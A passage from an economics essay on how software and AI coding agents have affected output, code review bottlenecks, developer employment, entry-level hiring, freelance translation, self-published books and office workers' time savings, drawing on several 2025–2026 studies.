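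Aum and Shin (2022), an earlier draft, describes the method, which compares firms in high-wage and low-wage regions and assumes that software and equipment cost about the same everywhere. If firms that pay higher wages use much more software per worker, software must be a good substitute for labour. The draft also found that firms with more software raised their prices further above their costs, by three different measures, and grew faster. So owners kept at least part of the gain.

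In the 2024 version, software accounts for two thirds of the fall in Korea's labour share between 1990 and 2018, with about equal contributions from replacing workers and raising mark-ups. In the earlier draft, software accounted for about half of the decline over a longer period, so the exact fraction is uncertain. The firm data cover only software that firms bought from outside, not the in-house systems that matter most in Bessen's account. Korea may also differ from other countries.

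### Money that goes back into software

A growing share of American output goes into making software and doing research. Koh and colleagues' 2019 figures imply that businesses, non-profit organisations and governments together spent about 1.4% of GDP on software, research and artistic works such as films in 1947, and 5.4% in 2017. Over the same period, this spending rose from 8% to 27% of all investment.

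Most of what Americans invest in software, research and artistic works goes to keeping up the existing stock. Depreciation rose from 71% of this investment in 1947 to 88% in 2017, so only about $12 of every $100 invested in 2017 added to the stock. Chip makers have similarly needed more researchers just to keep up the same rate of improvement.

Software companies reinvest less of their revenue than one might expect, given how quickly their products go out of date. Microsoft spent about $32 billion on research and development in the year to June 2025, which was 12% of its revenue and equal to less than a third of its profit. It also spent about $65 billion on buildings and equipment, including data centres. Microsoft is unusually large and profitable, so its figures are a poor guide to smaller firms.

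Money reinvested in software goes first to developers as wages, and benefits customers only if the new software is better. Official figures can't measure how much better it is, because statisticians value in-house software at its cost plus a standard mark-up. A program that costs $1 million and saves its owner $10 million enters the accounts at little more than $1 million. The rest of the benefit appears in the owner's profit or in lower prices for its customers.

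### How far the gains spread

Nordhaus's 2% and the labour share are percentages of different things, so innovators can keep very little of the gains even while workers' share of income falls.

If a program is worth $1,200 to its customers and they pay $200 for it, they are $1,000 better off. Suppose the vendor spends $120 on wages and $60 on other costs, and keeps $20 of extra profit, about 2% of the total gain of $1,020. If the vendor later needs only $100 of wages and keeps $40, wages fall from 60% of its revenue to 50%. The customers still gain $1,000, but the labour share doesn't include this gain because it isn't anybody's income.

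Workers' total pay can rise even when labour's share of income falls. If that share drops from 60% to 55% while the economy doubles in size, workers as a group earn 83% more. Some may still earn less than before, especially if software has taken over the work they were good at.

Customers probably received most of the gain from software that many companies sell or anyone can copy, judging by how far prices fell and how little innovators usually keep. The 2026 price rises suggest that customers may not keep all of it. The gains from in-house software spread less widely. Developers were well paid for writing it, and a few large firms kept an advantage that their rivals couldn't copy. Studies of concentration and mark-ups show that these firms grew and became more profitable, but don't measure how much of each dollar they saved reached customers.

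## Programming with AI since 2022

GitHub, the website where most programmers store and share their code, launched Copilot in June 2022. It was the first AI coding tool to become popular, and it suggested the next few lines while the programmer typed. In early 2025 AI companies began to offer agents such as Claude Code, which edit several files, run the program and correct their own mistakes while the programmer watches. Since May 2025 programmers have also been able to hand a whole task to an agent and check the result when it has finished.

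GitHub publicly records each stage between writing code and publishing a product, so researchers can follow the gain from these tools step by step, which they can't do with Bessen's national figures. Developers save a batch of related changes as a commit. When a piece of work is ready, they open a pull request to ask colleagues to review the changes and add them to the main program. Each project's code is kept in a repository, and its developers periodically publish a numbered version for people to use, called a release.

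### From code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through these stages. People tend to try a new tool when they are busy, so a before-and-after comparison would credit the tool with work they would have done anyway. The researchers therefore paired each adopter with a developer who had been about as active and had opened a pull request on the same date a year earlier. Going back a year also avoided a comparison group in which many people were using AI without the researchers knowing.

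The table shows how much each developer's weekly output had changed 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column adds up the three effects, although they come from different people. The autocomplete users started in 2022 and the agent users in 2025.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Agents the developer watches | Agents that work alone | All three (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,630% |
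| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not estimated | +30% |

Commits rose six times as much as releases. Agents write long-winded code, which inflates line counts but can't explain this gap.

Some of the rise in commits could still come from busy developers being more likely to adopt tools. To see how much, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. Developers who bought a paid GitHub subscription became much more active at first, but the effect faded within about five weeks. Commits stayed about 23% higher after developers adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, compared with 109% for AI agents that developers watch.

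The estimate for releases is the least reliable, because Demirer and colleagues had to leave out most developers, who had published no releases in the weeks before adoption. The estimated effect was a 29% increase for Claude Code users and close to zero for users of GitHub's own agent and OpenAI's Codex.

The 180% also overstates the growth in total commits, because it is an average of each developer's percentage change. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average change is 55%, but the total rises by only 11%. With agents they watched, the least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits and the most active quarter made 62% more.

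Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. If the earlier stage's output grows by a factor A and people put in no more effort, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

[0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3).

The 0.75 means that, for small changes, 1% more output at one stage raises output at the next by about 0.75%. The exponents come from an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for the effort of checking and assembling it.

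Autocomplete multiplied the lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula five times, from lines to files and on up to releases, predicts a 9% rise in releases, close to the 10% that Demirer and colleagues observed. Even with an unlimited supply of code, the predicted rise would still be about 9%, because A^(−3) is already near zero when A is 3.28.

That result depends on fitting two numbers to five observations of a single tool and assuming that every stage works the same way. Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised. Agents also had larger effects than the model predicts, because they do some of the work at later stages themselves. Agents that work alone raised pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34%.

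### New apps with few users

Demirer and colleagues also counted new products in the big app stores, though a release has little value if nobody uses it. Apple's store added 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. The monthly number of new apps in Google's store had been falling for years, but it recovered from about 42,000 in January 2025 to 60,000 by mid-2026. New Chrome extensions rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000.

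Total use of new apps did not rise. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. Between 2024 and 2025, these totals stayed roughly level for Apple and Google apps and kept falling for Chrome extensions. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

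The additional apps may be poor, or good ones may be going unnoticed among so many because people have limited attention. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. Most apps were already free to download, so price is unlikely to have been the obstacle, and cheaper programming gave users no new reason to try one.

App stores also leave out a lot of software. Businesses build systems for their own staff, and if Schmidt is right that restaurant owners and teachers will make their own tools, most of those tools will never reach an app store.

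### Code review as the bottleneck

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied companies using records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The records cover 718 firms and about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026. Firms take very different amounts of time to get a new tool through security checks, legal approval and trials, so Chen and Stratton compared firms that had adopted AI with similar firms that had not yet adopted it.

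Early AI assistants raised lines of code by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. These effects are much smaller than those on GitHub, partly because they average over whole firms, including developers who never used the tools.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting the tasks and complete features that teams closed in Jira, a project-tracking system. Both rose slightly, but by too little to distinguish from chance. For agents, the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. Teams might have closed the same number of tasks but taken on bigger ones, so they also trained a model to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time.

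The extra code was held up in review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Some of this may be useful, since catching an agent's mistake in review saves trouble later. But in the meantime, firms accumulate unfinished code without producing much more software.

### How much faster a team can get

As Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, points out, a developer who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for reviews, go to meetings and coordinate with colleagues. This is Amdahl's law again. If a task takes up a share s of the time and a tool makes it free, output can rise to at most

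1 ÷ (1 − s)

times its old level. If writing code takes 30% of the time, the limit is 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43.

Slower reviews lower the limit. A feature might take a team 100 hours, with 30 spent writing code, 20 reviewing it, and 50 on everything else, such as deciding what to build, testing and meetings.

| What AI changes | Writing | Reviewing | Everything else | Total hours | Output per hour |
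|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Writing takes half as long | 15 | 20 | 50 | 85 | 1.18 |
| Writing is free | 0 | 20 | 50 | 70 | 1.43 |
| Writing takes half as long, reviewing half as long again | 15 | 30 | 50 | 95 | 1.05 |
| Writing is free, reviewing takes twice as long | 0 | 40 | 50 | 90 | 1.11 |
| Writing and reviewing are both free | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 2.00 |

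In the rows where reviewing gets slower, the gains are 5% and 11%. Both are consistent with Chen and Stratton's estimates, but a 43% gain would be far outside them.

The same arithmetic limits job losses. If customers wanted no more software than before and writing code took no time, at most 30 of the 100 hours of work would disappear, so at least seven in ten developers would keep their jobs. This limit holds only while each feature needs the other 70 hours, and teams may find ways to cut some of them.

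Experiments that time developers have produced unclear results. In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, randomly allowed or forbade AI on tasks that experienced open-source developers had chosen themselves. The developers took 19% longer when they could use it. METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first experiment worked 18% faster with AI and the new recruits 4% faster, but neither result was clearly different from zero.

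METR considers the second experiment unreliable because many developers now refuse to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, and METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than it measured.

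### Developer jobs since 2022

Small gains in finished work give firms little reason to cut staff, and the number of American software developers has kept growing. Bessen reports that it reached a record 2.5 million in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. He estimates that output per developer grew 6.0% a year between 2022 and 2025, up from 3.9% over the previous two decades.

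If AI caused all of that acceleration, it had made the average developer about 6% more productive after three years. That is far less than a 180% rise in commits, but it is consistent with Chen and Stratton's upper limit of 12% for finished work. Bessen calls the evidence only suggestive because it covers just three years and depends on an uncertain price index.

Crane and Soto (2026) of the Federal Reserve reached a less optimistic conclusion in *AI and Coder Employment*. In late 2022, about 5.7 million people, including web developers, database administrators and some scientists, worked in occupations that rely heavily on programming. Their number grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT and only about 1% a year afterwards.

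Slower growth in the industries that employ coders could explain part of the slowdown. Crane and Soto therefore calculated how many coders there would have been if their number in each industry had grown at the same rate as the industry's total employment. Relative to this benchmark, coder employment has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release than it did before. Over three years, this adds up to roughly 500,000 missing jobs.

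Crane and Soto do not claim that AI destroyed 500,000 jobs. Many people who would have become coders found other work, perhaps using the same skills. Interest rates also rose in 2022, and a new tax rule that year made companies spread the cost of research, including most developers' salaries, over several years instead of deducting it at once. A statistical test found a break in the series in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released, but the gap opened mainly from mid-2024. When Crane and Soto made their group of coders a quarter larger or smaller, about half of the estimates were no longer statistically significant.

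These findings are compatible with Bessen's. At about 1% growth a year, a group of 5.7 million would gain fewer than 200,000 people by early 2026, but software developers, who are part of that group, gained over 400,000. The other coding occupations, such as programmers and network administrators, must therefore have shrunk by roughly 200,000. As in earlier decades, some of these people may have kept the same job under a new title, so Bessen's figure probably overstates the growth in coding work.

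Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment at firms that adopted AI agents. Their estimates exclude a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, but for engineers they exclude only a fall of more than 13.8%, so the study could have missed a moderate loss of engineering jobs.

Developers' pay doesn't suggest that they have received much of the gain. Crane and Soto found no break in coders' average wages in 2022. Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, puts average pay for American software developers at about $148,000, slightly higher than in 2021. These averages can mislead, because they also rise when firms stop hiring beginners.

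### Fewer beginners

The losses have been mostly among young people. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index as showing that the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024. Over roughly the same period, advertisements for software jobs recovered. By October 2026 the job site Indeed listed almost 15% more of them than in February 2025, while its total listings fell by 7%. Senior roles accounted for 71% of the growth in software listings between May 2025 and May 2026.

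AI did not start the slump in software job listings. Pallás (2026) points out in *Good Night, and Good Luck* that listings peaked before ChatGPT existed. In October they were still about 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level. Technology companies had hired very heavily during the pandemic, but a correction after that hiring would not obviously explain why senior jobs have recovered so much better than junior ones.

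In *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, studied people aged 20 to 24 in all the occupations most exposed to AI, including secretaries and customer service staff as well as programmers. Their employment fell because fewer people were going straight into these jobs from outside the workforce, for example after finishing a degree, not because employers laid off more of them. The effect on national unemployment is at most 0.1 percentage points so far.

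Unemployment figures would miss much of the damage. The American household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a computer science graduate who worked in a café as a student and never finds a programming job counts as an unemployed café worker.

Autor and Thompson's account of expertise offers one explanation. Junior developers used to do many of the small, well-specified tasks that agents now do, while reviewing code and choosing a design take experience. If AI removes the easier tasks, fewer people can do the remaining job, as happened with accounting clerks. Accounting clerks' average pay rose, but there is little sign yet of a similar rise for developers.

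Students have noticed, and enrolment in American computer science programmes has been falling. Some graduates are finding work elsewhere. *AI tooling replaces entry-level coders as smaller businesses pick up the hiring slack* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026) reports that smaller firms are doing some of the hiring.

If enrolment stays low, experienced developers could become scarce in the 2030s. Senior developers start as juniors, but each firm has a reason to leave their training to others, because a rival can hire them away. Whether a shortage matters depends on how much experience the job still requires by then.

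### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Some companies have said that AI let them cut staff. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who argue that AI will change work gradually, think most of these announcements are misleading. Their *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026) examines three prominent cases from that year.

The payments company Block announced 4,000 layoffs in February, and its founder, Jack Dorsey, credited AI. But Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. One of its data scientists said she had seen very limited gains in productivity. Snap, which makes a messaging app, dismissed about 1,000 people in April, shortly after an activist investor had demanded cuts. About 150 of the jobs were in its augmented-reality division, which would be strange if AI were replacing programmers across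 the company. When the software firm Intuit cut 3,000 jobs in May, journalists linked the cuts to its new deals with AI companies, but its chief executive said the cuts had nothing to do with AI.

Employers have reasons to blame AI for job cuts. In one survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59% of American hiring managers admitted that they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than money trouble. In another, of more than 1,000 executives worldwide, 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had done so because of AI they were already using.

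Since March 2025 New York State has asked companies to tick a box on their mass-layoff notices if AI was a cause. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026 one company, the coffee company Nespresso, had ticked it, for 46 of the about 25,000 workers who had lost their jobs.

The New York figures probably understate the effect of AI, because a company can honestly say that it is restructuring, and citing AI on the official notice invites bad publicity. But a company that wants to impress investors has an incentive to overstate AI's role, so neither its press releases nor its official notices are good evidence.

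Layoffs are also a poor measure of AI's effect on employment, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. Firms mostly adjust by hiring fewer people, which fits the evidence on beginners. Crane and Soto point out that when hiring and firing are expensive, a firm that expects AI to replace some of its work soon may stop hiring before AI has made it more productive.

### Work that nobody would have done

Some of the time saved has gone into work that previously wasn't worth doing. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. According to its report, *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), they estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise.

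The exact figure is uncertain. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered only broad ranges as answers, such as 0–20% and 20–40%, so an average based on the midpoints could be wrong by up to ten percentage points even if everybody answered accurately. The staff were also judging a product that their employer sells.

GitHub's rewrite of its Copilot agent is a bigger and more concrete example. Large programs often keep an old design for years because replacing it would occupy a whole team without giving customers anything new. In 2026 GitHub moved the program that runs the agent from TypeScript to Rust, a language in which programs usually run faster. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, describes it as a rewrite GitHub could not have afforded before agents.

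The new version has more than 800,000 lines of code and took about 14.5 weeks, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). GitHub kept publishing updates throughout. Jovanović notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026) that headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 of AI use. That leaves out the other people who helped or reviewed the changes.

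By one estimate, the work would once have taken a whole team a year or two. Five developers on the median salary of about $133,000 would cost roughly $665,000 for one year, while the engineer's pay for 14.5 weeks and the AI bill together come to about $157,000. GitHub had not thought the rewrite worth the old price, so its value to GitHub lies between $157,000 and $665,000, and the gain could be anything from almost nothing to about $508,000. The same reasoning applies to the 27% at Anthropic. People do the most valuable work first, so the tasks they add when work becomes cheaper are usually worth less than the ones they were already doing.

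Anthropic paid for a similar rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code and is part of Claude Code. Willison (2026) puts the cost at about $165,000 at the prices customers pay for AI. The new version started about 10% faster on Linux, but otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) describes how Microsoft also moved Copilot Cowork from Python to Rust while customers were using it. Rewrites like these could undo a little of the bloat that Wirth complained about, since software often stays slow because nobody can justify the cost of fixing it.

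The rewrites also show how a team can get around the review bottleneck. GitHub divided its 800,000 lines among 128 pull requests, averaging more than 6,000 lines each, too much for a colleague to check closely. The Bun rewrite added more than a million lines in a single pull request. Its developers relied on a test suite with a million checks and on AI agents that reviewed each other's code for faults. When they found an error, they corrected the process that had produced it as well as the faulty lines.

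This works because, in a rewrite, the old program already does what the new one should do, so nobody has to decide what to build, and a computer can compare the two. A team designing a new product has no existing program to compare it with.

### Deciding and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecast on this difference. They divide software work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it. In their view, AI compresses the middle stage, but better models alone will not be enough to automate the other two. A team building a hospital's booking system, for instance, has to find out what nurses, managers and patients want and settle their disagreements. After building the system, it has to connect it to the hospital's records, train the staff and take responsibility when something breaks. A prototype can make a chief executive think the job is nearly done when most of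 the work of turning it into a product is still to come.

The evidence for this forecast stops in spring 2026. Chen and Stratton's records end in March, and the developers Demirer and colleagues followed had all adopted their tools by the end of 2025. Agents were already improving quickly in that period. Among developers who started using Claude Code in its first weeks, the effect on commits had levelled off, then rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. By October 2026 agents were involved in one in three pull requests on GitHub, up from fewer than one in ten a year earlier.

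Demirer and colleagues themselves expect better AI to ease the bottlenecks, Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Each new kind of tool has taken on a later stage of the work. Autocomplete only helped with writing code, but agents can now open pull requests and review other agents' changes. In the example of the 100-hour feature, if reviewing took no time, the limit on output would rise from 1.43 times the old level to 2 times. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the remaining 50 hours are the ones they had in mind. The rewrites don't contradict them, because most of the decisions had already been made in the old program.

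If output per developer did double, employment would hold up only if customers bought twice as much software. Bessen thinks software jobs could shrink if customers stopped wanting new or better products, as eventually happened with cloth, or if nobody needed to design and check software any more. The flat use of new apps could be an early sign that consumers are losing interest in new software. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the market, since about a third of American coders work for firms that design computer systems for other organisations.

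## Time saved by AI in other office work

John Maynard Keynes expected people to take much of the benefit of better machines as free time. In his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, he forecast that living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times as high within a century, and that a fifteen-hour week might then be enough.

Income per head in Britain and the United States has risen about as much as Keynes expected, but hours have fallen far less. In the American survey data for 2004 to 2023 used in *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025), 37.5% of people give their usual week as 40 hours and another 30.8% work longer. Growth would have allowed a much shorter week. If output per hour rises by 2% a year and people take the whole gain as free time, a 40-hour week shrinks to 15 hours in about 50 years. Apart from the longer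 holidays and earlier retirement that Mokyr mentions, people mostly took the gain as income.

Graduates gained the least free time. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst, which found that leisure increased most among the least educated adults. In 2008, Peter Kuhn and Fernando Lozano reported that more American men regularly worked over 48 hours a week than 25 years earlier, with the largest increase among the highly educated and highly paid. Higher pay lets people afford more free time but also makes each free hour more expensive. A consultant who could earn $200 an hour gives up that much by going home an hour early, while a shop assistant might give up $15.

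### Fourteen minutes a day

The most detailed evidence on what office workers do with the time AI saves comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are useful, including accountants, lawyers, office clerks and teachers. In late 2024 they invited 115,000 people and received about 25,000 complete replies from 7,000 workplaces. Statistics Denmark linked each reply to monthly payroll records, so the researchers could follow people's earnings, hours and occupations from well before ChatGPT's launch until December 2024.

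They asked people how often they used chatbots and roughly how much time they saved on the days they used them. An answer of 15 to 60 minutes counted as 37.5 minutes, so someone who saved that much once a week saved 7.5 minutes per working day, or 1.6% of an eight-hour day. The average user saved 3%. The table gives the results for some of the occupations in minutes, and shows what people who saved any time did with it. Respondents could give more than one answer.

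| Occupation | Minutes saved per eight-hour day | Spent some on other tasks | Spent some on leisure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing professionals | 29 | 86% | 8% |
| HR professionals | 17 | 90% | 7% |
| Legal professionals | 12 | 85% | 6% |
| Office clerks | 11 | 86% | 5% |
| Accountants | 8 | 82% | 3% |
| Teachers | 3 | 85% | 4% |
| All 11 occupations | 14 | 85% | 6% |

About 30% also did more of the task that the chatbot had sped up, and 7% took longer breaks.

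Chatbots also created work. About 17% of users had taken on new tasks because of chatbots where the employer promoted them, and about 8% had done so where it did not. Of the new tasks related to AI, 35% involved checking chatbots' output or making sure that people used them properly, and another 26% involved fitting chatbots into existing routines. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot had new work because of them, mostly dealing with pupils who had. For example, a teacher might have to work out whether a pupil wrote an essay.

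### No change in pay

Humlum and Vestergaard found no difference between how chatbot users' pay and hours changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and how those of similar colleagues who didn't use chatbots changed. Their estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2% in either direction. Users earned about 9% more than those colleagues if their employer encouraged chatbot use and 4% more if not, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed.

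That limit is only just tight enough to be informative. If pay rose in line with output, a 3% saving would raise it by about 3%, which the study excludes. But if workers received a third of the gain, their pay would rise by 1%, which is too small for the study to detect. The heaviest users provide better evidence. People who said they saved more than an hour a day, at least an eighth of their working time, had no detectable rise in pay either. Some may have overestimated the saving, but almost 98% of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

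In an interview quoted in *Generative AI is not replacing jobs or hurting wages at all*, Humlum suggested that firms might be keeping some of the gain. He also said that saving time on emails does little for earnings "if you cannot really take on more work" or do something else of value. Even a few minutes saved in one person's day need another use. An office clerk who finishes the morning's letters early can tidy the files, but that work may be worth little.

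Employment also changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that didn't. The share of young workers fell in several of the Danish occupations, as it has among American programmers, but it fell no faster at firms that had adopted chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that adoption could explain at most 0.14 percentage points of a fall of about 0.6. Their comparison would miss the effect of firms that stopped hiring beginners in anticipation of AI, whether or not they had adopted it.

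Chatbot users changed occupation more often than non-users, especially into IT support and clerical jobs. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. This gap overstates the effect of chatbots, because people often change jobs for higher pay and the comparison group is mostly people who stayed in their jobs.

The records stop at the end of 2024, when most users had a chatbot that answered questions and drafted text. Tools that finish whole tasks could save larger blocks of time, so the 3% figure is a poor guide to time savings in 2026.

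### Less email, as many meetings

Software logs are more reliable than people's own estimates of the time they save. Microsoft ran a trial at 66 firms in which a random draw decided which of 7,137 office workers received Copilot, an AI assistant built into their email, meeting and writing software. Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 80% who used Copilot spent two fewer hours a week on email in the second half of the six-month trial and worked less outside regular hours.

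Some of the saved time became leisure. In an earlier analysis of the trial, regular users spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email. About 50 minutes of that saving, a little under a quarter, came outside regular working hours.

The rest of the saved time stayed in the working day. Regular users gained almost four hours a week in email-free stretches of at least half an hour. They answered as many emails as before, spent as long in meetings and finished about as many documents. The logs can't show whether users used the quieter hours to think harder about the same documents, which would count as an improvement in quality, or worked at an easier pace.

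Dillon and colleagues suggest that people changed only the parts of their work that they could change alone. A worker can decide how to deal with her own inbox, but she needs everyone else's agreement to shorten a weekly meeting. Very few colleagues had Copilot in the trial, and even in the teams with the most licences, on average only 37% of a worker's close colleagues had one. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a whole department changes how it works.

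### Longer days

Jiang and colleagues found the opposite of what Keynes expected. They used the diaries of about 124,000 people from 2004 to 2023, collected by the American Time Use Survey, which asks people to account for the previous day in 15-minute intervals. To estimate how exposed each occupation was to AI, they had a language model compare its official task descriptions with about 9,000 influential AI patents. Management analysts were among the most exposed, and barbers and dancers among the least.

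After ChatGPT's release, the weekly working hours of people in occupations at the 75th percentile of that ranking rose by 3.75 relative to those of people at the 25th percentile. Over the whole period, the same difference in exposure was associated with 2.25 extra hours a week. The extra work took more time from socialising, relaxing and travelling than from screen time.

To explain why a productive tool might lengthen the day, they adapt a model that Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1987. A worker receives a fixed sum plus a share β of what she produces. In the model's simplest form,

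β = m² ÷ (m² + r × c × σ²) and effort = β × m ÷ c,

where m is output per unit of effort, c is how quickly extra effort becomes unpleasant, r is how much the worker dislikes risk, and σ² is how much luck affects measured output. If all four equal 1, the worker gets half of what she produces and her effort is 0.5. A tool that makes her 10% more productive raises her effort to about 0.6. Software that monitors her more accurately and halves the effect of luck raises it to 0.67, because the employer can tie more of her pay to results.

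The model leaves out people's wish for more free time as they get richer. When Jiang and colleagues add this, the effect on hours depends on workers' bargaining power, because those who keep more of the gain can better afford to work less. As the researchers predicted, the working day lengthened most where a few employers dominated hiring and in industries where competition led firms to pass the gain on to customers.

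The increase of 3.75 hours looks too large to attribute to chatbots alone. It is more than a tenth of the sample's average working week of 35.2 hours, and the diaries cover only the first year after ChatGPT's release. Exposure measures what AI could help with, not who used it, and analysts and barbers differed in many other ways in 2023. In Denmark, the 11 occupations' share of all recorded hours stayed at about 20% throughout. If people in those jobs had worked a tenth longer while everyone else's hours stayed the same, the share would have risen to almost 22%.

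The studies may still be compatible, because a diary includes unpaid work at home that a payroll record may miss. The Copilot trial did measure work outside regular hours, and found less of it. But the trial gave Copilot to a few people whose colleagues and customers expected no more of them than before. Once everybody has the tool, clients may expect work sooner. Nobody has yet run a trial large enough to test this.

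### Translators and freelance writers

Employees in these studies kept their jobs and pay, but freelancers who did similar work lost orders within months of ChatGPT's release. *AI doesn't end scarcity. It relocates it* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026), a commentary in *Fortune*, cites a study of more than three million job postings on a global freelancing platform. Demand for translation into Western European languages fell by about 30%, and demand for the most routine writing, such as company "About Us" pages, fell by half.

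Another study they cite found that the most experienced and expensive freelancers lost at least as much as the rest. This differs from programming, where beginners have suffered most, but it fits Autor and Thompson's account of expertise. Software took over the difficult part of a translator's job, which was knowing two languages well. More people could do the remaining work, such as checking names and formatting.

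The figures are second-hand and cover one platform, so they don't measure the total loss of work for translators. Some clients may have moved the work to their own staff, who could now use a chatbot. Candelon and colleagues also report that freelancers whose skills complement AI earn about 40% more than others, though these freelancers may have been earning more already.

Job postings for translators can fall even when people want just as many translations. A small hotel that once paid $50 to have its website put into Spanish may now have it in eight languages for almost nothing, without using any of a translator's time. In these trades, the premise that people stay necessary has failed.

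Who gains from the time saved also depends on how a firm buys the work. A firm that employs a marketing assistant pays the same salary whether a web page takes two hours or ten minutes. A firm that hires a freelancer for each page can stop as soon as it can make the page itself, which immediately saves it the full fee and costs the freelancer the same amount.

### More books, few of them read

Self-published authors are a test of what happens when people can produce more without asking an employer or colleagues. According to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, the number of new e-books on Amazon rose from about 120,000 a month in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, studied a sample of more than 330,000 of these books and ran detection software on over 50,000. The share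 in which it detected AI-written text was close to zero until 2022, about 30% in 2023, 45% in 2024 and above 60% during 2025.

The average new book became worse by every measure used, attracting fewer ratings, selling less and receiving fewer stars. But because there were so many more books, the number of moderately popular ones rose. The gap between AI books and others also narrowed from 2023 to 2025.

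Much of the gap reflects which authors used AI. Newcomers and authors whose earlier books had few readers were more likely to use it. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, just over a third of the gap remained. Authors who had been publishing before ChatGPT released more books than before, rather than being driven out.

Readers gained much less than the number of books suggests. In the simplest version of the model that Reimers and Waldfogel use, the benefit to readers is proportional to

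ln(1 + the sum of all the books' appeal).

Suppose there are 1,000 books with an appeal of 0.001 each. Their total appeal is 1, and the benefit is ln 2, or 0.69. Another 1,500 equally good books would raise the total to 2.5 and increase the benefit by about 80%. If the extra books had only a tenth of the appeal, the total would be 1.15 and the benefit would increase by about 10%.

In the May 2026 version of the paper, books containing AI text raised the benefit to readers by less than 1% in 2023 and by about 7% in 2025. A later version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), describes the gain only as modest. Even that may overstate the benefit, because in this kind of model an additional book can never make readers worse off, since they can always ignore it. In practice, someone who wants a good gardening guide may have to look through a dozen bad ones to find it.

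The extra books can also take sales from better ones. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) matched 14,419 self-published novels to daily sales records. Books with substantial AI text made up a large share of the catalogue and a smaller share of sales, but still sold on a commercial scale. Buyers were not told whether any of the novels contained AI text.

The surge is mostly confined to Amazon. New ISBNs, the codes that publishers register for books, fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024. People had limited time for the extra output, as with the new phone apps that hardly anyone uses.

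### Why minutes rarely become time off or lower prices

An insurance office might have 100 staff who each earn $60,000 a year. If a chatbot saves each of them 3% of their time, the office gains the equivalent of three full-time workers, worth $180,000 a year, but that time is spread across all 100 people at about 14 minutes a day each.

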